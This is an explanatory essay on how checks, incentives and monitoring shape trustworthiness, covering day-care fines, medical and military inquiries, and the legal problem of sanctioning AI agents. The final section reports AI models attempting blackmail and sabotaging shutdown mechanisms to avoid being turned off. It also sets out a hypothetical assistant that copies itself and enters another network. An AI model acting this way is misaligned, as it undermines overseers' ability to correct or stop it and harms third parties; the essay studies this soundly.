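The best-known field evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child left after that. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, these centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late collections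 per centre per week, calculated from the study's figures.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The result is hard to attribute to chance, even with only ten centres. Lateness rose more in each of the six centres with a fine than in any of the other four. If the fine had made no difference, a random draw would have picked the six centres with the largest increases only once in 210 times.

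Many people who cite the study think the fine replaced an obligation with a purchase. A parent who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now see the extra time as something she had bought, and cheaply, since a babysitter in Haifa cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The money went to the owner, and the teacher got none of it. If they are right, m fell and didn't recover when the fine ended.

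However, Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation, which doesn't assume any change in the parents' consciences. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who came late. They might have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child, and so avoided being late too often. A small fine gave them reason to think that nothing worse would happen. Lateness rose over three or four weeks, which fits the idea that parents were testing the centre's reaction, and it stayed high because they had no new reason to be afraid. On this account, the fine failed because it deterred parents less than the vague threat it replaced. In the algebra, the parents' estimate of F fell and m stayed the same.

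It is hard to tell which explanation is right from lateness alone, because both predict that lateness would rise and stay high after the fine ended. If the fine destroyed parents' guilt, a council should hesitate before auditing honest clerks, but if it only revealed how little the centre would do, the council just needs to avoid announcing a trivial penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine increases lateness, and they suppose that a very large one would have got every parent there on time.

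A French city had better results. Deschamps and Pénin (2016), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that delays had fallen significantly five months after Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its municipal day-care centres. They credit three features of the scheme. Parents helped to design it, and the city justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by the expense. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the city could exclude the child.

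Both explanations of the Haifa result are consistent with this. Consulting parents may have preserved their sense of obligation, while the threat of exclusion meant they couldn't assume the fine was the worst that could happen. Because the city introduced all the measures at once, one can't tell which of them mattered. The case does show that fining late parents doesn't always backfire.

Online respondents who read a description of a similar day care said they would be late less often if it fined them, and they went back to their original answers when the fine ended. These imagined reactions made control look less harmful than the field study did, whereas those in Ziegelmeyer's questionnaires made it look more harmful than the paid game did. Hypothetical answers seem to be unreliable in both directions, which matters when pollsters ask people what would make them trust something.

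### Callers who could invent donations

Staff at an American call centre telephoned people to ask for charitable donations. They earned more if they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to make some up. The company rang back a sample of the supposed donors. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) worked with the company to secretly vary how often the callers heard that a call-back had exposed a false pledge.

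A significant fraction of the callers behaved as economists' "rational cheater" model predicts, and invented more pledges when the company seemed to be catching fewer. But a substantial proportion didn't respond to the change. Callers who thought the company treated its staff well were less likely to exploit the apparent drop in detection.

This is roughly what one would expect if m varies from person to person, as it did among the council's imaginary clerks. The company needed the call-backs for some callers but not for others, and it couldn't easily have known in advance which were which. The link with good treatment suggests that callers' scruples about cheating this employer depended partly on how it treated them, and not only on their character. Decent management might therefore have made some callers more honest. But nobody assigned good treatment at random, and cheerful callers might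 both cheat less and think better of their boss.

The experiment also provides some evidence against a strong version of crowding out. If monitoring had been spoiling the callers' motives, they should have become more honest when they noticed less of it, but those who reacted became less honest. The test is limited because the company never announced that it trusted the callers. A caller who heard about fewer false pledges may have concluded that the company was careless rather than trusting.

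### Do rules for knaves make knaves?

In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, Frey (1997) applied the idea of crowding out to constitutions, arguing that laws which treat citizens and politicians as crooks risk destroying their goodwill towards the state. Designers who followed Hume's rule and assumed that everyone is a knave would then end up with more knaves, and the next designers would see the need for even stricter rules. The economist Samuel Bowles similarly concluded from the Haifa fines and other experiments that policies that rely on self-interest can backfire when many people have better motives.

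Frey thought a constitution had to be strict enough to deter exploitation and still convey trust, which is hard to draft. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) identify two common arguments for strictness. One is that people are knaves unless something restrains them. The other, closer to Hume's own position, is that harm grows faster than misconduct, so designers should plan for the worst case even if the average official is decent. For example, a treasurer who steals ten times as much as her colleagues may do a hundred times as much harm if she bankrupts the town. Frey and colleagues object that both arguments leave out how strictness affects everyone else.

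This objection matters more in some jobs than in others. One soldier who fires into a crowd can do more harm than a thousand slightly demoralised soldiers, so an army should accept some resentment to stop him. In a school, a single lesson is rarely a disaster and nearly everything depends on the ordinary teacher's enthusiasm, so the average matters more than the worst case.

Legal enforcement can make people less trustworthy even when it hurts nobody's feelings. Bohnet and Frey, with Steffen Huck, modelled people who decide whether to enter a contract with a stranger who might break it. When courts are weak, people choose their partners carefully, so trustworthy people have an advantage. When courts are strong, nobody gains by breaking a contract. Courts of medium strength lead people to stop being careful but don't deter cheats, so trustworthy people lose their advantage. Their laboratory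 experiment supported the prediction that weak enforcement encourages trustworthiness and medium enforcement discourages it.

This finding is a problem for the view that checks can simply replace character. A hospital that relies on the regulator may stop checking references. If the regulator is only moderately good, patients could end up less safe than when the hospital had to vet staff itself. The finding also makes half-finished reforms look risky, since a country that is strengthening its courts has to pass through a stage when they are only moderately effective.

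In a survey of the wider evidence, Frey found compelling support for crowding out and also for crowding in, where an outside intervention strengthens good motives. In some cases crowding out outweighed the normal effect of a reward or penalty. So it is too simple to say that control always destroys motives. The argument about constitutions can also be reversed. If politics corrupts people anyway, firm limits might preserve whatever virtue politicians start with, because nobody has to watch a cheating colleague prosper. Students from countries with stronger institutions cheated less, which is at least consistent with this.

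The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts the worry and proposes a way to design rules that avoid the problem. He calls Hume's approach "deviant-centred", because it fits the rules to the worst people, and prefers a "complier-centred" approach that starts from the many who already behave well for reasons of their own. Tough new penalties for slackers, for example, may lead hard-working colleagues to weigh up the benefits of slacking, which they had never thought of as an option.

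Pettit would begin by screening, choosing suitable people and removing bad options before anyone has to punish. He would then use mild sanctions that fit the way decent people already think, such as the good or bad opinion of colleagues, and keep severe penalties in reserve for the occasional knave. British medicine works rather like this. Most surgeons experience the regulator's system as a yearly conversation with an appraiser, and only a few ever face the loss of their licence.

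Pettit's scheme depends on finding the knave in time. Escalating penalties work well for a teacher who is often late, because the school gets several chances to respond. They are much less useful when the first offence is a massacre, and Pettit would then have to rely on screening or on limits to what one person can do.

### Nurses, politicians and pollsters

Even if checks improve conduct, people might trust others for different reasons. In the 2024 Veracity Index, a regular Ipsos poll in Britain, around nine in ten people said they trusted nurses to tell the truth, and around one in ten said they trusted politicians to do so. Gallup found a similar gap in the United States in late 2024, when about three quarters of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of nurses highly and fewer than one in ten said the same of members of Congress.

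The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveyed 30 countries in 2023. It found that 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 44% had little or none. More people trusted the police (63%) and the courts (54%), and fewer trusted political parties (24%).

This is hard to explain if people trust because of checks. Politicians face elections, an opposition, the courts, a hostile press and rules about declaring their income. Journalists investigate the expenses of few nurses. If trust simply grew with the number of checks, people would trust politicians at least as much as nurses.

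Part of the answer is that societies put the most checks where they see the most temptation. A large expected penalty gives little reason for trust if the gain from cheating is larger still. A nurse with little to gain may be safer to trust than a heavily watched minister who awards contracts worth billions. Comparing professions by their checks can therefore mislead, because people may trust heavily checked professions less on account of the temptation rather than the checks.

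The checks on politicians also produce bad news. An opposition party has a motive to accuse the government of lying, and does so whether or not the accusation is true. Every scandal that a journalist uncovers is evidence that the check works, but readers mostly learn from it that another politician was dishonest. When a ward sister corrects a nurse's mistake, the public never hears about it. The bad news that public checks produce could partly explain why, as O'Neill observed, reported trust fell while accountability expanded.

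Trust may also depend on whose side someone is on. A patient and her nurse both want the patient to get better, whereas a politician has to disappoint somebody, and many voters chose his opponent. In the OECD survey, 69% of people who felt they had a say in what the government does trusted it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. This fits Hardin's view that we trust those who have a reason to take our interests into account, but it doesn't show that having a say creates trust, since people whose party is in power may be more likely to report both.

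The nurses' high ratings need not come from their character alone. British nurses must be registered, work under supervision and can lose their careers for misconduct. Few patients could describe these arrangements, and people who had never heard of them would probably rate nurses much the same. The polls do rule out the simple claim that people add up the checks on a profession and trust it accordingly. They don't show whether the checks, by keeping bad nurses rare, helped to create the reputation that people now rely on without thinking about it.

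Stated trust is also a poor measure of reliance. O'Neill noted that patients who distrust consultants still want their operations. Someone may trust nurses most to tell the truth and still want a surgeon to take out her appendix. Pollsters ask about honesty or ethics in general, but people rely on someone for a particular task, under particular conditions, and often because everybody else does. For the same reason, a government can lose most of its approval without losing much of its citizens' compliance.

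### What people say would make them trust AI

Surveys about AI include more direct questions about safeguards. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and early 2025. The study was a partnership between the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped fund it. KPMG sells advice on governing AI and checking that it works properly, so it stands to gain if people want more of both. The university's researchers designed the survey and analysed the answers.

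Only 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Around four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as monitoring of its reliability, human oversight, clear accountability and independent verification. Surgeons are subject to mostly the same kinds of check, and people in very different countries seem to find them reassuring.

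But the respondents could welcome a safeguard without having to accept a higher price or a slower service. Hardly anyone would say that independent verification makes them trust a product less. The online parents who expected a fine to make them punctual are a reason not to take such forecasts literally. A better test would offer people the same AI system with and without an independent check, at different prices, and record which version they used and what they let it do.

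About two thirds of the respondents already used AI regularly, well above the share who were willing to trust it, so many people weren't waiting for the safeguards they said they wanted. Some were no doubt using it for things like a birthday poem, where a mistake does no harm. Others may have had little choice because their employer had adopted it. Either way, a company that looked only at its sales figures would see little reason to add those safeguards.

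## Case records: surgeons and soldiers

Surveys record what people think of checks but not how checks fail. When checks on surgeons fail badly enough, governments order an inquiry, and its files show who noticed the problem, whom they told and what happened next. Armies have left similar files. These cases were not experiments, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the Indonesian road audits, but they concern deaths and injuries that no experimenter could arrange.

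### How a surgeon gets to operate

A British surgeon spends five or six years at medical school, two more as a junior doctor and usually about eight in surgical training. A senior surgeon decides how much of an operation the trainee may do alone. These years are both an upbringing and a check, because the people who teach trainees how surgeons behave also decide whether they pass. The General Medical Council licenses doctors and keeps a separate register of those who have completed specialist training.

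Even after a surgeon is licensed, each hospital decides which operations he may do there. Private hospitals call this granting "practising privileges". It is a simple way to limit power. A surgeon with good results on hernias still needs the hospital's permission to transplant livers.

Once a surgeon becomes a consultant, the senior grade, nobody routinely watches him work. Colleagues discuss deaths and complications at regular meetings, and cancer surgeons also review their patients with oncologists, radiologists and pathologists in a multidisciplinary team. Some specialties, including heart surgery, publish death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons also go through appraisal and revalidation. If someone complains, the General Medical Council can investigate, and a tribunal can restrict the surgeon's work, suspend him or strike him off.

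The early stages mostly select and shape surgeons, while the later ones are mostly there to watch and punish them. Medical school records predict later discipline only weakly, so some bad surgeons will get through, and the later checks have to catch them. Those checks depend heavily on what a surgeon's colleagues notice and are willing to say. Several of these checks barely existed in the early 1990s, when too many babies were dying after heart surgery in Bristol.

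### Bristol: dedicated staff and no monitoring

The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) estimates that 30 to 35 more babies under one year old died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical English unit. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, the death rate was about double the rate elsewhere, and sicker patients didn't explain the difference. The panel, chaired by Ian Kennedy, said its report was "not an account of bad people". It found the staff dedicated and greatly concerned about suffering, though some lacked insight and they often worked badly together.

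Almost no outside check existed, and nobody was monitoring the quality of care. A national advisory group on specialist services thought that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were doing it, while the college thought that the advisory group or the hospital trust was.

By 1990 the Bristol doctors had figures showing that their results were poor compared with those of other British units, but they took comfort from one good year and carried on. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the chief executive in 1990, then collected data and showed them to more and more colleagues. They told him to verify his figures and discuss them with the people whose work worried him, though nobody told him he was wrong to raise the matter. By 1992 a member and an official of the advisory group also had evidence of the high death rate but didn't share it with the rest of the group. The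 chief executive had let it be known that staff shouldn't bring him problems to solve, and one of the two surgeons, James Wisheart, was also the trust's medical director. The hospital didn't formally stop the operations until 1995.

Bristol counts against the view that good motives are enough, but it doesn't show that the lack of monitoring caused the deaths. The panel rejected underfunding as the explanation because other units were just as short of money and had better results. Monitoring was likewise missing throughout the NHS, and other units still did better, presumably because of their skill and teamwork. Monitoring might not have prevented Bristol's bad results, but it could have ended them years earlier.

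The parents had assumed that somebody was overseeing care. The panel found that they trusted the system and that few knew there were no agreed standards of care. Like the Czech women who trusted a qualified cosmetic surgeon, they relied on checks they had never examined, but in their case the checks did not exist.

The General Medical Council belatedly struck off the senior surgeon and the chief executive, who was also a doctor, and barred the second surgeon for three years from operating on children's hearts. The panel recommended that appraisal and revalidation be compulsory and that information about results be published.

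### Shipman: a second signature

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, was licensed by the same regulator as surgeons. He killed patients, most of them elderly women, with injections of diamorphine (medical heroin). The UK government's *Learning from tragedy, keeping patients safe* (2007) recounts that a jury convicted him in 2000 of murdering 15 of them. An inquiry under the judge Janet Smith later concluded that he had killed more than 200.

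The check on cremations should have been well placed to catch Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients. A second doctor had to confirm the cause of death before a cremation, but the first doctor could choose the second, who collected a fee and usually took his colleague's word. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring surgery whose partners countersigned Shipman's forms, told the coroner that far too many of his patients were dying. The police investigated and found no cause for concern. They didn't check for a criminal record, so they missed his 1976 conviction for drug offences that included forging prescriptions. He killed three more people before the police arrested him that September, after he forged the will of a patient whose daughter was a solicitor.

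The GMC knew about Shipman's 1976 convictions and let him off with a warning. According to Digital Health, Smith wanted a permanent electronic record of any restrictions on a doctor to follow him from job to job. It is hard to say how much this would have helped. *Shipman Inquiry reprimands medical profession* reports that she thought it impossible to know whether his patients would have trusted him less if they had known about his past. A doctor who once forged prescriptions to feed his own addiction is very unlikely to be a murderer, so a sensible employer might have hired Shipman anyway.

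Smith also blamed the attitude of other doctors. The Independent's *Shipman report finds doctors put own interests ahead of patients* quotes her as saying that among doctors "it was not done" to report a colleague to the GMC. She thought the GMC had weakened its revalidation plans so much that they wouldn't work. Revalidation finally began in 2012, but a doctor like Shipman might well pass it, since many of his patients adored him and would have given him excellent feedback.

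The UK government conceded in its response that no system offers complete security against someone as devious as Shipman. He is about as close as medicine has come to Hume's knave, and the most promising defence against such a man is to limit what he can do unnoticed. Since September 2024, an independent medical examiner has had to review every death in England and Wales that doesn't go to a coroner, so a doctor can no longer choose who checks his death certificates.

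### Paterson: plenty of checks

By the time the breast surgeon Ian Paterson came under suspicion in Birmingham, the NHS had far more checks than during the Bristol deaths. A multidisciplinary team discussed his patients, and outside assessors inspected the service. Even so, he carried out unnecessary and unapproved procedures on more than 1,000 patients over 14 years, according to Diss Express' *Further two inquests into deaths of rogue breast surgeon's ex-patients opened*. In 2017 a court convicted him of 17 counts of wounding with intent and three of unlawful wounding, and he is serving a 20-year sentence.

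Ian Kennedy, who had chaired the Bristol inquiry, also investigated Paterson's main NHS employer. His *Review of the Response of Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust* found that the trust hired Paterson in 1998 knowing that his previous hospital had suspended him and made him work under supervision for a time. The trust therefore had better evidence about him than most employers have about the people they hire.

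Paterson's colleagues soon noticed that he sometimes left breast tissue behind after a mastectomy, which is supposed to remove all of it. This raised the risk that the cancer would come back. In 2003 one of them audited 100 of his patients, and the hospital trust asked a senior clinician to investigate. The report made recommendations about both his surgery and the way the team worked. Managers acted on the ones about teamwork, and he went on operating as before for nearly four years.

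The oncologists who treated his patients afterwards worked for another trust and felt nobody was listening. They could have refused to treat women he had operated on badly, or gone to the GMC. Instead they sent some women back for more surgery and treated others as if they had never had a mastectomy. This repaired some of the damage he had done but also made it less visible. Kennedy thinks they should have told the GMC, but he attributes their choice to a wish to do the best for the patient in front of them.

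Managers saw an efficient surgeon who helped the trust meet its targets. Kennedy wrote that "good news was preferred to true news." The board heard about a favourable outside review in 2005 but not about the 2004 investigation or two less favourable inspections.

In 2007 a newly appointed surgeon saw some of Paterson's patients and raised the alarm again. The trust opened an investigation under its disciplinary procedure, which made everything confidential. When it later brought in an eminent surgeon to watch Paterson operate, it didn't tell him that earlier reports had criticised the tissue left behind. The observer still criticised Paterson's technique. Paterson had agreed at the end of 2007 to stop the two procedures at issue, but he sometimes broke that agreement, and the trust didn't suspend him until 2011. He also practised privately at two hospitals run by the company Spire. Verita's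 *Executive summary and recommendations*, from a review of Spire's conduct, records that the trust's chief executive told one hospital's director about the problem in December 2007 and the other hospital's director in May 2008.

A national inquiry led by Bishop Graham James concluded in 2020 that Paterson could have been stopped in 2003 and should have been in 2007, according to Mills & Reeve's *The Paterson Inquiry report*. James accepted that no procedure or regulation can prevent malpractice on its own. Patient Safety Learning records that he recommended that a hospital investigating a doctor should suspend him if it sees any risk to patients, and should share its concerns with anywhere else he works. Sharing concerns has little downside. Suspension would have protected hundreds of women from Paterson, but suspending surgeons after every complaint would also keep many harmless ones from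 their patients for months.

The French surgeon Joël Le Scouarnec kept practising for more than a decade after a court gave him a suspended sentence in 2005 for possessing images of child abuse. A colleague warned managers at his hospital, and the doctors' professional body knew about the conviction, but nobody stopped him from treating children. In May 2025 a court in Brittany convicted him of raping or sexually assaulting 299 people, most of them child patients. Unlike Shipman's forged prescriptions, his earlier offence bore directly on whether patients were safe with him.

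### Why armies obey

Soldiers raise a harder version of the problem, because an army is usually better armed than the people who are supposed to control it. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the professional ethos of its officers keeps a modern army obedient. In his view, their education and careers teach them to see themselves as servants of the state. He concluded that politicians should leave purely military matters to the officers, who will stay out of politics in return. He distrusted the alternative, filling the officer corps with the government's political friends, because it makes the army a prize for whichever party is in power.

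Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats politicians as principals and officers as agents. An officer who dislikes a policy can carry it out faithfully or "shirk", for instance by dragging his feet or exaggerating what it would cost. His choice depends on how far his wishes differ from the politicians', how likely they are to catch him and how severely he expects them to punish him. This is close to the inequality for the council's clerk. Feaver gives ethos a role, since officers who share the politicians' aims need less monitoring, but he thinks Huntington left monitoring out of his account.

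Feaver argues that the Cold War counts against Huntington, who had expected that America could keep a strong professional army only if its liberal society became more conservative. Society did not become more conservative, yet the officers mostly obeyed, under close civilian monitoring. But their obedience may have been over-determined, in Hardin's sense, because civilian checks and the officers' own values could each have produced it. President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 fits both explanations. Truman punished a general who had publicly opposed his policy, as Feaver's theory requires, and MacArthur gave up command of his armies without resistance, as an officer who believed in civilian control would.

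Military law lets commanders punish small offences themselves and sends serious ones to a court. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of his soldiers' war crimes if he knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Without the "should have known" standard, a commander's safest course would be never to ask what his soldiers were doing.

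### Two keys

The American military screens the people who work with nuclear weapons and also limits what any one of them can do alone. Before anyone may work with the weapons, reviewers check their medical, personnel and security records. Supervisors and doctors then keep watching for drinking, debt, depression and other signs of trouble, and can take the person off duty. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people present must know enough to spot a wrong move by the other. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre normally has to do the same before anything launches.

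Screening makes it less likely that a dangerous officer will serve on a missile crew, and requiring a second key limits what he can do if the screening misses him. Nobody has ever launched an American nuclear missile without authority, but that doesn't prove the checks work, because perhaps no officer ever wanted to.

The two-person rule works less well against misconduct that both officers have learned from the same colleagues. In 2014 the US Air Force suspended about half of the missile launch officers at Malmstrom base in Montana over cheating on proficiency tests. All had passed the screening, and investigators discovered the cheating only because they were looking into drug use. Cheating on a test is much less serious than starting a war, but the case shows that two officers who work together aren't always independent checks on each other.

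The two-person rule for nuclear weapons does not apply to the US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

### The SAS in Afghanistan

Australia's Special Air Service Regiment picks its soldiers through an arduous course and trains them intensively. If selection and training alone could guarantee good conduct, we would expect to see it in this regiment. In 2016 the head of the army asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, an independent official, to investigate rumours of war crimes. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, led the inquiry.

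The IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) describes "credible information" that members of the special forces unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two more. It implicates 25 current or former personnel. Credible information means roughly reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the inquiry had no power to find anyone guilty. Most of the victims were prisoners, and none of the incidents involved a doubtful decision in the heat of battle. Some patrol commanders, who were corporals or sergeants, reportedly ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers then put a weapon or radio beside the body so that the victim would look like a fighter in photographs.

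The soldiers had extensive training in the law of war, and Brereton met no witness who claimed to have misunderstood it. But a new trooper also learned from his patrol commander, whom Brereton's report calls a "demigod" with the power to make or break his career. An Australian Department of Defence (2024) report on the aftermath describes a sub-culture of elitism that passed its lower standards on to junior soldiers. So the patrol reshaped some soldiers' standards, whatever their parents and instructors had taught them.

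Patrols had to report each engagement, and officers assessed complaints and could start an inquiry, but headquarters depended on accounts from the people it was meant to be checking. Troop commanders usually watched from a distance, for sound tactical reasons, and couldn't see what happened inside a compound. Staff officers polished reports to avoid questions, often without knowing that the underlying story was false. Military lawyers explained what a report had to contain to show that a killing was within the rules. When Afghans complained, assessors tended to assume that they wanted compensation or were spreading enemy propaganda.

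Brereton traces much of this to qualities that armies rightly value, such as loyalty and trust in subordinates. He excuses higher commanders from criminal blame partly because few people would have imagined elite soldiers doing such things. That may be fair to the commanders, but it also means that confidence in the soldiers' character weakened the checks on them, since a commander who thought less highly of the SAS might have asked more questions.

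The report also makes a rare comparison between the SAS and the 2nd Commando Regiment, which fought in the same war under the same law. Brereton found no consistent pattern of misconduct among the commandos. He attributes this to their officers, who stayed in practical command, whereas in the SAS the sergeants and corporals had gained more control than their officers. He admits, though, that the commandos may just have been better at keeping misconduct secret.

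A sociologist uncovered all of this, not the formal system, as Australian Defence Magazine's *Brereton IGADF redacted report released* (2020) notes. The special forces' commander had commissioned her to review their culture, and insiders told her the rumours. Brereton's team then interviewed 423 witnesses, many of whom talked frankly only at a second or third meeting. The law compelled them to answer but barred prosecutors from using what they said, or anything that followed from it, against them. In the clerk's inequality, the inquiry reduced the penalty, F, for those who talked in order to raise p, the chance of catching those who had given the orders. Brereton thinks witnesses would probably have stayed silent otherwise.

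The consequences have come slowly. In 2020 the chief of the defence force announced that the army would disband an SAS squadron and that the task group would lose a unit citation, but a new defence minister soon overruled him on the citation. In 2024 the government took medals from several commanders for what had happened under their command. LiFO's *Ο πιο παρασημοφορημένος εν ζωή στρατιώτης της χώρας κατηγορείται για εγκλήματα πολέμου* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the special investigator's office, which had no access to the alleged crime scenes, had charged only two people. One is Oliver Schulz, who has pleaded not guilty. Formosa Deportiva's *Tiempos desafiantes por delante* (2026) reports that his trial should begin in 2027. The other is Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated living soldier, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering five detainees or ordering their murders. He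 denies it, and did so in an October 2026 interview with a Sydney radio station (The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026)). In 2023 he lost a defamation case in which the judge found several of the allegations substantially true, on the lower standard of proof that civil courts use.

Some former soldiers accused the inquiry of bullying witnesses. A review by the IGADF (2026) examined recordings of interviews with 57 witnesses and found no shouting, no abuse and only two delays in granting a break, the longer of about 27 minutes. It accepted that the questioning had distressed some witnesses and may have worsened existing mental illness. But the office that set up the inquiry also ordered the review, so critics may want someone else to check.

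### The people who spoke up

In each of these cases, the misconduct or bad results continued until somebody chose to report or act, and often for years after that. Information alone didn't stop them. The panel in the Bristol case called the hospital "awash with data", and the health department already had a national database of hospital deaths, but nobody thought of using it to compare hospitals.

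Those who did speak were often newcomers or outsiders. Reynolds worked at a different surgery from Shipman. The surgeon who restarted the Paterson investigation had only just arrived, and the sociologist had never been a member of the SAS. Newcomers have fewer friends to lose and aren't yet used to the way things are done. Four or five cases can't establish a pattern, but if there is one, an organisation could use it by rotating staff or bringing in outside reviewers.

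This supports the rival view up to a point, because no rule made Bolsin keep collecting his figures. Doing so didn't help his career in Britain, and he moved to Australia. But people who expose wrongdoing needn't be unusually virtuous. The solicitor who exposed Shipman's forgery was defending her mother's real wishes and her own inheritance. David McBride, an Australian military lawyer, leaked documents that led to some of the first press reports about killings in Afghanistan, although he has said his main concern was that commanders were investigating soldiers too readily. In 2024 he was jailed for the leak, becoming the first person to go to prison in connection with the affair. A country that wants people to report misconduct can make reporting less risky, as the immunities did for Brereton's witnesses, so that it takes less courage.

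Inquiries are a biased sample. Nobody commissions one when a senior surgeon takes the scalpel from a trainee in time, or when a sergeant tells a soldier to lower his rifle. Deterrence is even harder to detect, because a surgeon who decides not to operate drunk gives his colleagues nothing to report. These cases can therefore show how checks fail, but not how often. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time, and Kennedy deliberately looked for faults in the system rather than people to blame. Measuring how much depends on people speaking up would require comparing these hospitals and patrols with similar ones where a colleague objected in the first week, but those cases are seldom documented.

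## Legal and economic analysis: punishing and rewarding AI that can be copied

When the General Medical Council strikes off a surgeon, the penalty falls on one person, who loses his living, minds losing it, and can't come back under another name with the same skills. Accountability and repeated interaction both rely on facts like these. The wrongdoer has to last long enough to be found, have something to lose, care about the future, and be the one who bears the penalty. People meet these four conditions so reliably that lawyers seldom need to mention them, but an AI system could fail all of them.

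### Fines, prison and shame

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, examined which of the usual ways of keeping a human agent loyal would work on an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks such as booking flights with little supervision. Few have a ready equivalent. A company can pay its chief executive partly in shares, but neither bonuses nor fines would influence a system that wasn't built to value money. Prison and shame likewise deter only someone who minds being confined or cares what others think.

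Dismissal comes closest, since the user can switch the system off. But this may be expensive if a business depends on the system, and a capable system might resist.

Kolt thinks that fixing this by building AI that does care about money or freedom could backfire. Suppose a woman's AI assistant has savings of its own and wants more. When it picks her phone contract, it has a reason to choose whichever company pays it a commission. The law tries to prevent this kind of conflict of interest among human agents. An assistant that valued its freedom would have a reason to stop her switching it off, which would weaken the one sanction on humans that has a counterpart for AI.

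Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A customer service system that misstates a company's policy because the case is new to it lacks competence, and a bigger fine won't fix that. Many AI failures are of this kind, but not all. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

They draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Kolt's. In their view, AI agents already have goals, in the modest sense that they persistently try to bring certain things about, and those goals never quite match what the developer or user intended. If so, it is too late to avoid conflicts of interest by keeping AI free of interests, and the law should look for something it can take away from AI agents. Kolt's warning matters most for an AI that would otherwise do as it was told, and less for one that is already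 working against its user.

### Which AI did it?

In a story by Arbel and colleagues, set in 2030, a householder lets his AI assistant speed up his slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends some cheap open-source agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. An AI that identified itself as a particular build of the assistant approved one of the connections, and nobody will admit responsibility for the approval.

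An investigator would want to know which person was behind each action. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin" identity, and it is enough to sue the householder or a developer. Deterring the AI itself also requires "thick" identity, which means sorting the copies and programs into units that each pursue a stable set of goals.

They explain why with a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter her. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can take them, so only a penalty on both twins will deter them. The right target for punishment therefore depends on what the twins want, and the same is true of the seventeen copies. If each copy aims only for a faster connection, whoever provides it, punishing one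 achieves nothing because the other sixteen will carry on.

Developers already face a version of this problem. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves), partly because a model that expects to disappear may try to prevent it. As Arbel and colleagues point out, this promise helps only if the AI is acting to preserve its weights rather than, say, a single conversation with an unfinished task.

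There is little evidence on whether AI models act to protect their copies. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that this was the only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But such a warning might also increase resistance by evoking stories about machines that fight for their lives.

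### Who has the reputation?

Repeated interaction encourages good behavior only when someone has a reputation to lose. With AI, that could be the running instance, the model version or the company. An instance, which is one copy working on one job, may last only minutes. It has no next customer, so like an official who retires tomorrow, it has little reason to protect its reputation. A model version lasts longer and may serve millions of people, but the developer eventually replaces it with a new version that may behave differently. The company lasts longest, and it has customers and shareholders to lose.

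A surgeon's reputation helps strangers predict how he will perform and gives him a reason to behave well. An AI's reputation serves the first purpose better than the second, so in Fearon's terms it is more useful for selection than for sanction. An AI version's record over a million jobs is in one way better evidence about the next job than any surgeon's record, because the next copy starts out identical, though different instructions or tools can change what it does. But the version may gain nothing from being chosen again, and so may have no particular reason to protect its record.

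The sanction falls on the company instead. A company that loses customers over its model's conduct has a reason to retrain the model, so repeated interaction can still improve AI indirectly. Kolt mentions an argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to reputational damage. But this pressure works best when the victim is a customer. The defence contractor in the story never bought the assistant, and the householder got the faster internet he asked for.

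### Making it expensive to start again

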